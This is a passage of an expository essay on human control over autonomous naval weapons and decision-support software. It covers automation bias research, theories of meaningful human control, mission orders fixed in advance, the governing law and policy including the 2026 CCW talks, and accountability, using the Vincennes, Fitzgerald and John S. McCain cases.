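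A second reviewer helps only if they judge the advice independently. Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews followed wrong automated advice, and missed events the automation had not flagged, as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events. If two reviewers would each catch half of the wrong recommendations, a quarter get through when they judge independently, but half get through when one simply follows the other. On the *Vincennes*, four people reported that the airliner was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently.

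When a decision takes minutes, the reviewer should see the sensor data before hearing the first decision-maker's conclusion. When only seconds remain, a second person will usually approve by reflex. The commander can instead permanently assign one person to look for evidence that a target is friendly or civilian, with authority to call a halt. On the *Vincennes*, that person could have monitored the aircraft's altitude while others dealt with the boats.

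### How far the experiments carry over

Students and online volunteers have no naval training and risk nothing by being wrong, so the size of an effect among them is a poor guide to its size among a warship's crew. The direction of the effect is more likely to be the same. Hutchins and colleagues cite an experiment in which trained naval air-defence personnel showed several of the same biases as other people, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

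Airline pilots are a closer comparison because they work in trained crews under time pressure. But usually nobody is trying to deceive them, and their instruments are more reliable than a guess at a stranger's intentions. Civil navigators, like naval crews, use radar and encounter false AIS positions, but most collision risks develop over minutes and both ships normally want to avoid colliding. Results from navigators are therefore most useful for patrol and boarding decisions, and least useful for missile defence.

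The most relevant test would use full crews in a ship's combat information centre, with realistic decision windows, missing data and advice that is sometimes wrong. It would need many crews. The TADMUS test had eight teams. If none of eight teams in a new test followed a piece of wrong advice, the true share of teams that would follow it could still be as high as 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 20 teams, it could be as high as 14 per cent.

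## What counts as human control, and what the rules require

An officer who approves a recommendation he cannot assess is still formally in control of the weapon. The British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons in 2013 to rule out such approvals. The phrase is now also used for self-driving cars and uncrewed ships, but nobody has settled what it requires. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, note that many discussions never say what the control is for.

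### What the control is for

One reason for human control is safety, since a person can catch the machine's mistakes. If that is the only reason, control is worth having only if it prevents harm. If trials showed that an automatic gun hit fewer friendly aircraft when nobody could interrupt it, someone who cared only about safety would remove the switch that lets an operator stop it.

Others want human control so that the use of force stays lawful. Somebody has to decide whether a ship is a military target and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), states that the law of armed conflict places obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines". The person in control must therefore know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to apply the law.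 But a commander who has established that an area contains only enemy warships can make the judgment hours ahead, as long as the facts do not change.

The argument from dignity is that a machine cannot understand what a human life is worth, so it should never decide to end one, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. The argument doesn't apply to weapons that target only objects, such as a gun that shoots down missiles. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that people cannot meaningfully control. Critics of the dignity argument reply that when a naval mine kills a sailor, nobody has decided to kill him in particular either. Warships are an awkward case for both sides because the weapon targets the hull, but the crew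 are inside it.

Control can also make somebody responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. On this view, the person must be close enough to the decision to deserve blame for it.

How much human control is enough depends on what the control is for. When a supersonic missile leaves five seconds to respond, an automatic gun may satisfy all four purposes if the captain understood the gun and chose to switch it on. A very accurate drone that finds and attacks patrol boats by itself might serve safety but would still violate dignity.

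Some accounts of control do not require anyone to press a button. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions. "Tracking" means the system responds to its users' reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "Tracing" means at least one person who designed or used the system understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. The *Jarrett*'s gun failed the tracking condition when it fired at chaff. The captain wanted to destroy threats to his ship, but the gun responded only to movement, and the chaff matched its criteria.

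Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) points out that armed forces already spread control over many people. A pilot who bombs a set of coordinates that others chose and reviewed may never see what is there. If control had to rest with the person who releases the weapon, many ordinary attacks would not count as being under human control. This is a fair description of military practice, but spreading control also lets each person assume that someone else has checked. That is why staff treated the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship as ordinary intelligence.

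### The case that control is unworkable

Albrecht and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that an operator can be responsible for what an AI system does only if the operator is significantly involved in its decisions and has the expertise to evaluate them. Their argument is conceptual, with no new experiments, but it addresses ships and underwater vehicles directly.

The first condition cannot be met when communications are poor, because an operator cannot intervene in each decision of a vehicle he cannot reach. Under water, he usually has only slow acoustic signals. Even with a working link, an operator ashore misses some things a crew would notice, such as an odd vibration or how the hull moves in the waves. Albrecht and colleagues accept that he may still be able to intervene, but less safely. A working group of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping,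 agrees that every autonomous ship needs a human master who can intervene when necessary. It would allow that master to be ashore, where his control would depend on the link.

Time pressure and lack of expertise defeat the second condition. Albrecht and colleagues compare the result to a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. If the light stands for a decision to attack, pressing the button does not improve the decision or make the person properly responsible for it. Automation bias can undermine even an expert who has enough time.

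A person added to a system designed to work alone cannot keep up with it and still check it properly. Proper checking takes away much of the speed that justified the system. Navies removed people from the task to gain speed and safety, but meaningful control requires putting them back. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that such control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy.

The dilemma is real, but its severity depends on the link and on what the operator needs to see. Suppose an underwater vehicle can classify one object a minute. If the operator insists on full sonar images, a slow acoustic link can deliver only about two an hour, which slows the vehicle thirtyfold. If a 50-kilobyte picture is enough, the same link can deliver 45 an hour. The smaller picture may leave out details the operator needs, but a navy can test whether it does.

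### Whether the conclusion follows

If human control is impossible in a task, navies can drop either the control requirement or the task. Albrecht and colleagues would drop the requirement only in some cases. Where responsibility gaps must be avoided, as they suppose may be true of autonomous weapons, they call highly autonomous AI unjustifiable and recommend decision support instead. Where the stakes are lower and tests clearly demonstrate safety, as may be the case for a cargo ship or a survey vehicle, they would let other forms of oversight replace direct control.

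A driver who cannot see through fog has to slow down or stop. Likewise, a navy that finds it cannot supervise an underwater attack is not excused from the duty to supervise, but it can comply by not attacking that way.

But the impossibility of human control justifies a ban only if the missing control matters more than the harm the ban would do. This is plausible for an underwater vehicle hunting ships, because the attack can often wait for contact with an operator, or the navy can use another weapon. It is not plausible for a gun defending a crew against a missile. The operator is on board, has a working link and knows his equipment, so he lacks only time, and a ban could lead to the deaths of everyone on the ship. Albrecht and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons as a single class and so miss this difference.

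Their fallback, decision support, helps only if the officer has the time and evidence to disagree with the system. They say it avoids the problem because a person is in charge from the start, but the person who presses a button when a light comes on may be using a decision-support system. If time pressure and automation bias make approval meaningless in an autonomous system, they can do the same in an advisory one.

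Human control does not always cancel the benefit of automation. A mine-hunting vehicle's mission may involve thousands of choices about depth, course and sonar settings, and perhaps three about what to destroy. A person can make those three decisions and leave the rest to the vehicle.

The central dispute is whether humans must control each decision. Albrecht and colleagues assume that they must, at least for decisions with serious ethical consequences. They therefore rule out "human in command", an arrangement in which people decide only when and how to use a system. Anyone who thinks a commander can exercise control through orders given beforehand will disagree.

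### Orders fixed in advance

The most developed maritime version of this alternative is Ethical Control, a research programme at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university. Brutzman, Blais, Davis and McGhee describe the approach in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018). They start from the way commanders direct human crews, with precise orders that limit what subordinates may do while out of contact, and do not try to give a robot moral judgment.

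The commander writes the mission as a list of goals in a fixed vocabulary that both people and software can read. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, meaning something that prevents the vehicle from carrying on normally. The mission also states what the vehicle does next in each case. The following invented mission sends an uncrewed vessel to guard a harbour against uncrewed boats carrying explosives.

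| Goal | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the patrol area | Goal 2 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 2. Find a boat that fits the description within six hours | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Warn the boat and confirm that nobody is aboard | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Request permission, and fire once if it arrives within two minutes | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
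| 5. Return and report | End | Stop and signal position | Stop and signal position |

Because the mission has no loops, an officer can count every course it could take. Goal 5 has three possible endings. All three outcomes of goal 4 lead to goal 5, which makes nine courses. Counting back to goal 1 in the same way gives 27, few enough for the officer to read each one before launch and ask whether he would accept it.

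Software then checks the order for contradictions, using an ontology, a formal list of the terms in the order and how they relate. It could reject an order that told the vehicle to stay inside the harbour limits but also to follow a suspect anywhere, or one that allowed an attack without the approval the commander's rules require. Simulation and sea trials follow, and people certify what the vehicle can do before anyone sends it on a mission.

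Limits on area and time do much of the ethical work. Suppose that four fishing boats an hour cross the patrol area, and that the vessel's software mistakes one fishing boat in 1,000 for an explosive boat. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

where *n* is the number of fishing boats that pass. In six hours 24 boats pass, and the chance is 2.4 per cent. Over ten days 960 pass, and the chance rises to 62 per cent. If the vessel moves for six hours to a channel that 40 boats an hour use, the chance is 21 per cent. The software is the same in all three cases, so the commander who sets the area and the duration controls most of the risk. Mistakes may also come in clusters, for instance when low sun makes every boat look alike, which is a reason to limit the number of shots as well.

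The mission ends when the vessel finishes its goals, reaches a limit or receives a recall order.

### What an order cannot foresee

An order can cover only events that somebody anticipated. The enemy may surrender, a ferry may change its route, or survivors of a sinking may drift into the patrol area. A general instruction to stop when anything unexpected happens helps only if the vessel recognises the event as unexpected. If a fisherman is asleep below the gunwale, for example, the vessel may wrongly record goal 3 as achieved and move on to goal 4 without reporting a problem.

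Checking the order cannot prevent this, because software can confirm that the order forbids attacking a boat with people aboard, but not that the camera will detect them. No one can examine every image the camera might record in the way an officer can read all 27 courses of the mission. Ethical Control lets people inspect the decision rules, but perception still has all the weaknesses of learned classifiers.

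Human crews also misread what they see and sail with orders that become outdated. But a captain may notice that an order no longer serves its purpose without having been told how to recognize such a situation. An autonomous vessel lacks this ability, which matters most when the order permits killing.

The invented mission avoids the hardest case because goal 4 requires permission. Without that step, the vessel could attack while out of contact, and governments disagree about whether the written order would then amount to human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the Geneva talks asked delegations whether people can exercise judgment indirectly, before a system selects its target.

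Whether the commander or the machine makes the targeting decision arguably depends on how much the order leaves open. If the order describes the target so narrowly that the machine only has to measure something reliably, the commander has made the decision in advance. "A fast object a few metres above the waves, heading for the ship" nearly meets that standard. "Enemy patrol boat" does not meet it in a busy strait, because telling a patrol boat from a customs launch still takes judgment.

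### What the written rules require

Most of the binding law that applies to military AI does not mention AI. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever tools they use. A commander who relies on a label from decision-support software must still do what is feasible to verify the target.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States conduct these legal reviews themselves and need not publish them. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

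Lawyers disagree about whether advisory software counts as a "means or method of warfare". It probably should if it passes a target's position directly to a weapon, but probably not if it sorts merchant ships for an analyst. Under the rolling text, states should also review changes to a weapon that significantly affect how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The US Navy has retrained mine-detection models in six days. If it updated a targeting model at that pace, it would need about 60 reviews a year, unless lawyers settled beforehand which changes were too small to need review.

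The US directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. Its 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and says autonomous weapons must complete engagements within the time and area commanders intend. If they cannot, they must stop or ask the operator. This comes close to control through advance orders. The directive does not apply to mines or to systems that are not weapons. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 may change its provisions.

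Broader American policy does cover advisory software. Under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In January 2026, however, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that puts speed first and calls for contracts allowing "any lawful use" of suppliers' models. Suppliers cannot add their own limits under such contracts, so any limits have to come from the law and the department's own rules.

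In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. Governability includes being able to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. The principles include no minimum time for an officer to review a target and no rule on when a person must approve an attack, so two allies can both comply while giving their crews very different roles.

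Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers accountable for the responsible use of AI, and project teams to assess and manage ethical risks throughout a system's life. It covers tools that rank ships as well as those that guide missiles. Separately, the British government opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", wording that allows the degree of involvement to vary with the context.

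In its 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, the French defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that could change their own rules of operation beyond the limits people had set. It accepted partly autonomous weapons that can identify and engage targets, provided that commanders define the mission and keep control of it. This distinction excludes a machine that gives itself a new mission, but not one that carries out a badly written mission exactly as ordered.

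| Text | Status | Does it cover software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding law | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binding on states that have joined | Disputed |
| Law of the sea on boarding | Binding law | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy | No |
| US ethical principles | Internal policy | Yes |
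| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes |
| UK JSP 936 | Internal policy | Yes |
| French ethics committee's opinion | Advice to the defence minister | No |

The most detailed rules on human control are policies that a government can rewrite on its own, and a foreign crew harmed by a breach usually cannot enforce them in court. The binding rules are harder to change but barely address how software should present a target or how long a person should have to check it. The weapons rules are largely irrelevant to coastguards, and the EU AI Act covers only some of what coastguards do.

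### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have tried for more than a decade to write binding rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The experts' working draft of December 2025, known as the rolling text, defines lethal autonomous weapon systems to include those whose operators have set the target's parameters. On a plain reading, a Phalanx in automatic mode would qualify, although the text leaves room to exclude some types later.

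The draft would prohibit such weapons if their users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. The weapon should not significantly change its own mission through learning during an operation. These measures closely resemble the limits in an Ethical Control order.

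The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report keeps a definition of the weapons and a requirement for control and human judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes it as significantly watered down after demands from states including Russia and the United States. The final version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

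Those deletions matter at sea because a captain who switches a weapon to automatic depends on what engineers built and tested years earlier, and an investigator needs traceability to learn why the weapon fired. States can still require both, but the common text no longer includes those requirements.

States also disagree about what lies behind the agreed words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. In another transcript, Turkey says the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis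 of the report, is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

The review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

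Support for negotiations is wide, but the convention's decisions require consensus, so one state can block them. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the convention's parties in favour, about 55 per cent of the 128 states that the Los Angeles Times says have ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that in October, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate. States could take the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, but a treaty would not cover most of the relevant weapons if the main naval powers refused to join.

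Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. However, the law governing a naval captain's weapons did not change on 21 November. A future instrument would probably not cover the software that advises captains, since the talks concern weapons that act without them.

### Four tasks at sea

The accounts of human control and the written rules imply limits that vary by task. The table shows the delegation they can reasonably support together, though no single text sets it out.

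| Task | What people may delegate | Conditions | Point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging a vessel for inspection | Scoring and ranking, without approval of each result | An officer sets the threshold, staff sample rejected tracks, and a person opens distress alerts promptly | Whether ranking is already a decision about the crew |
| Recommending a boarding | Gathering evidence and proposing a vessel | An officer checks the original sources, identifies a legal ground and can refuse without penalty | Whether a software score can count as reasonable suspicion |
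| Defending against a missile | Selecting and firing, in automatic mode | The threat sets the deadline, the area and time are limited, friendly aircraft are clear, and a person can stop the system | Whether switching on the mode amounts to control over each shot |
| Attacking a ship | Searching, tracking, proposing a target and guiding the weapon | A person approves the particular ship on current evidence, and the weapon cannot switch to another | Whether an order that describes a type of ship is enough |

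Flagging raises the fewest objections because a person can correct a mistake before it does much harm. Albrecht and colleagues' reasoning would allow extensive automation here if tests showed low risk. The sampling and distress rules in the table are for vessels that the software ranks too low.

An AI model's risk score does not automatically meet the legal threshold for boarding a ship. On the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea generally lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's consent only on reasonable grounds to suspect one of a few things, such as piracy, slave trading or having no nationality. Other treaties and the flag state's permission can allow boarding in other cases. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation for any loss. A model that flags unusual movement has not identified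 any of these grounds, though its alert may be a good reason to look for one.

An AI system's score can count as grounds for suspicion only when the officer can name the facts behind it, for example that the ship has no valid registration, and check them without the software. An officer could object that human suspicion is also vague, and that courts accept an experienced sailor's sense that something is wrong. But the sailor can say what he noticed and answer questions about it.

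The objection based on dignity largely does not apply to missile defence, because the target is an object. A mistake would endanger people in friendly or civilian aircraft. The dispute over whether the captain controls each shot or only the conditions for shooting is partly about words. The practical question is whether he knows what else could meet the gun's criteria for firing at the time, because he needs that knowledge to judge whether to switch it on.

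The disagreement has the most serious consequences when it concerns attacks on ships, and it predates AI. In the 1980s the US Navy deployed an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk that could fly more than 200 nautical miles and then search for its target, but retired it in the 1990s. During a half-hour flight, a target moving at 20 knots can travel 10 nautical miles in any direction, so the missile may have to search about 314 square nautical miles and could find someone else's ship first. A five-minute flight reduces the area to about 9 square nautical miles. If an uncrewed vessel searches for six hours after its last contact, the area grows to about 45,000 square nautical miles.

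Defenders of wider delegation can argue that a machine-learning classifier may distinguish a frigate from a tanker much better than the seeker of a 1980s missile could. On the open ocean, where few other vessels resemble a large warship, an order to attack a particular class of enemy ship might lead to few mistakes. A navy at war also has reason to want weapons that jamming cannot stop. These arguments support longer searches than older weapons could justify, but they concern only identification.

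A correctly identified warship may have surrendered, or its crew may be abandoning it. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects shipwrecked sailors, and the law forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered. Surrender and abandonment are rare in a classifier's training data, and a crew can signal surrender in ways that no designer listed. Until a weapon can recognise both reliably, a person should look at the particular ship shortly before the attack. If a lost communications link makes this impossible, the weapon should not fire unless the ship is attacking.

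## Who answers for a machine-supported decision

An officer can study a ship before approving an attack and still be wrong. If people die, their families, a prosecutor, the navy and a foreign government may all ask who is responsible, but mean different things by the word.

| Kind of responsibility | When it applies | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Someone acted wrongly and had enough knowledge and control to act otherwise | Resentment, guilt, an apology |
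| Criminal liability | Prosecutors prove an offence, usually including the accused's state of mind | Prison, a fine or dismissal |
| Command accountability | Someone held command when the harm occurred | An inquiry, a reprimand or loss of command |
| State responsibility | A state's forces broke one of its international obligations | Compensation, and assurances that it will not happen again |
| Duty to explain and compensate | A state's forces harmed people who were no threat | An account of what happened, and payment |

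No court convicted anyone for the destruction of Flight 655. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a U.S. federal appeals court dismissed relatives' claims against the government, because they arose from combat, and against companies that built Aegis.

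The families received money, but no court ruled on who had done wrong. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and the reasons for it, which they cannot learn from payment alone.

### Accountable without being to blame

In the early hours of 17 June 2017, the US destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with the container ship *ACX Crystal* off Japan, and seven sailors died. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) uses the case to explain what the US Navy expects of its captains. The captain was asleep. The officer in charge of the bridge should have steered clear of the other ship and called the captain, but did neither. The Navy relieved the captain and brought criminal charges against him, which it later dropped for reasons unrelated to their merits. It also relieved commanders at three higher levels.

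US Navy Regulations call a captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute", and delegating a task does not reduce it. Filler explains in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the Navy removes captains who fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. A captain chooses who stands watch, decides how they train and influences whether a junior officer dares to wake him, so his part in a collision may have begun months earlier. The rule also removes the incentive for a captain to shed responsibility by handing the most dangerous tasks to someone else.

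But having to account for an accident is different from deserving punishment for it. Pyle quotes the journalist Vermont Royster, who wrote that such an accounting "can absolve as well as condemn". A captain who shows that he did everything anyone could reasonably expect has met his duty to answer, and the navy needs a reason other than the accident to remove him.

### The responsibility gap

Software can fail in ways that neither its makers nor its users expected. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this can leave nobody to blame. People deserve blame only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides responsibility. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.

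A machine that learns in use upsets this division because it changes its own rules. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its camera which ground is easy to cross, then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the vehicle based its choice on pictures it had collected on Mars, so nobody had enough control to deserve blame. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and must therefore deal with the gap in responsibility.

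Matthias's argument is weaker for a naval classifier that engineers train ashore and that changes only when somebody installs an update, because people choose each change and can test or refuse it. However, he also points out that nobody can look inside a neural network and see what it has failed to learn, and this is equally true of a classifier that stays the same between updates.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame:

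- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong target. They also cannot predict the choices of a system that learns, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commander sent the aircraft but did not control its choice of target.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. In his view, a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, so armed forces should not use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.

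Sparrow's argument does not condemn every weapon that sometimes causes an accident for which nobody is to blame. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 still resembled long-range artillery, and a gun that fires at anything fast and low is much less autonomous than the machine he imagines. But he also describes a fighter pilot who relies on AI to tell friend from foe. If the AI is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame for acting on its identification, and the same is true of a captain who relies on a classifier.

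### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply is that commanders accept the risk when they deploy a system. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will miss, and he answers for the order. But he also knows roughly how large the risk is, because gunners know how widely their shells scatter. A captain can accept the risk of a classifier's errors in the same way if he knows how often it is wrong in conditions like his. Without that figure, he does not know how large a risk he is accepting.

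*Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (Nalin and Tripodi, 2023) proposes classifying AI systems by the missions they suit. Commanders who deliberately used a system other than the suitable one would answer for the harm. If the suitable system made an unexpected and unethical decision, that decision would be treated like a human decision made in good faith. This gives commanders a strong reason to choose carefully. But good faith excuses people only if they also took reasonable care, and a machine does not act in good faith or take care. Any excuse must therefore rest on the care taken by the people who tested, classified and chose the system.

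Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes another reply, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous system does. If an admiral accepted this responsibility for a class of uncrewed vessels, bereaved families would know whom to question, and the admiral would have good reason to demand better tests.

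However, signing for a decision does not make the admiral guilty of something he could neither foresee nor prevent, and criminal courts do not convict people merely because they volunteer to take the blame. His signature can oblige him to explain what happened, to resign if necessary and to see that the victims' families receive compensation. These obligations close the gap in command accountability, but there may still be nobody who is morally to blame. Accepting that is sometimes right, because blaming someone who is not at fault would add another injustice. As Matthias notes, societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

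In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can share responsibility. On this view, no one person needs to have controlled everything, since different people set the limits, trained the crew and chose the weapon. But each of them may blame the others. Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from institutional choice or neglect, not from the technology. He warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance and lack of control, which concentrates the blame on people below them. Sharing responsibility therefore works only if a navy writes down in advance who must check what.

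### When the captain could not have known

Pyle, a Navy lawyer, argues that the existing American system can deal with machine decisions. Her paper opens with a captain on trial in 2026 because an autonomous system misidentified an approaching ship and did not alert the captain. Pyle asks why captains, who answer for unpredictable junior officers, should answer less for a machine that follows its programming.

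Lawyers use "command responsibility" for a narrower doctrine, under which commanders can be guilty of war crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable only if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act. The doctrine fits machines badly because a machine has no criminal intent and so commits no crime for the commander to prevent.

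American military law offers other ways to hold a captain responsible. A captain who uses a machine to break the law is liable just as he would be with any other weapon. He can also be guilty of dereliction of duty if he fails to supervise the system or learn its limits. Pyle's example is a captain who launches an autonomous system among fishing boats, some of whose crews may be fighters, without understanding how likely it is to misidentify them. Military law also punishes killing through simple negligence, which civilian courts generally do not treat as homicide.

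Military courts have interpreted these offences narrowly. In *United States v. Flaherty*, a driver's negligence killed six soldiers, and an Army review board overturned the senior passenger's conviction. The board required proof that the passenger actually knew the driver was being criminally negligent. Pyle adds that captains should not be liable for predictable mistakes within the risk that policymakers have accepted. A captain may also bear less responsibility if her superiors ordered the use of a system against her advice.

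Suppose a software update contains a fault that appears only when two radars report the same object at the same instant, and the fault causes an accident. The captain had trained the crew, run every check the Navy required and kept within the system's limits. He is hardly to blame, and a court would probably acquit him. The Navy could still relieve him for "loss of confidence", which does not require a criminal conviction.

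Pyle counts this flexibility as a strength because it covers cases the criminal law misses. In this case, using it to remove the captain would be unjust. His removal would make no ship safer, since every ship with the update has the same fault, and it might teach other captains to keep quiet about faults on their own ships. He should explain what happened, and the Navy should then question the people who could have found the fault.

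Pyle's comparison with junior officers also works better for programmed rules than for learned models. A captain who has sailed with a lieutenant for months can often tell when the lieutenant is tired or unsure. A classifier may work well for months and then misclassify an ordinary boat because of the light.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, despite having little control over it. Such blame protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

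One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault and had workers cut corners when testing valves. Newspapers nevertheless reported that human error was mainly to blame. Elish argues that the blame the operators received was out of proportion to their control, though she does not deny that they made mistakes.

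An officer who must approve a machine's recommendation within seconds is badly exposed to blame, because everyone else can point to his approval. Elish notes that this arrangement can arise by accident or by intention.

### The collision of the *John S. McCain*

At 05:24 on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The crew depended on software whose settings they misunderstood, though nothing in the published findings suggests that the ship's controls used machine learning.

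The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, investigated the accident, and PassageMaker reprints its 27 findings. The crew were moving control of the propellers from the helmsman's console to a neighbouring one, the lee helm, when a sailor accidentally moved steering control there too. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and thought the steering had failed, though nothing was broken.

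The lee helmsman then received an order to slow down. The two throttles were not linked on the touch screen, so he slowed only the port propeller, and the ship turned faster to the left. Sailors at the emergency steering position in the stern briefly put the rudder to port as well, which delayed the recovery. Pressing one emergency button on the bridge would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision.

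The steering was in "backup manual" mode, which let one console take control without confirmation from the other. Naval Technology reports that the crew used this mode because it gave more intuitive control. The touch screens made matters worse. The board, quoted by Riviera, noted that a sailor can feel the position of a mechanical throttle and others can see it. According to Paradies (2019), parts of the design, including the propulsion controls and the menus for transferring steering, did not meet the Defense Department's standards for equipment that people operate. Both of these functions confused the crew.

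The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between consoles, and training had not ensured that sailors could do it. The lee helmsman in particular was acutely tired. The NTSB's official summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures.

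People on the bridge had also made avoidable mistakes. They rearranged the controls close to other ships, did not notice the mismatched throttles and failed to give nearby vessels the radio warning that the captain's standing orders required. Singapore's investigators found that the tanker's crew had also done too little, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

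The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, at first faced charges including negligent homicide. Professional Mariner reports that he pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors at the helm pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty and lost a rank. After the collision, the Navy also removed Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the fleet. No public account mentions a penalty for anyone who designed, bought or approved the touch screens.

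In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would start replacing the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with mechanical ones in 2020. A Navy survey had found that crews preferred mechanical throttles (Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*).

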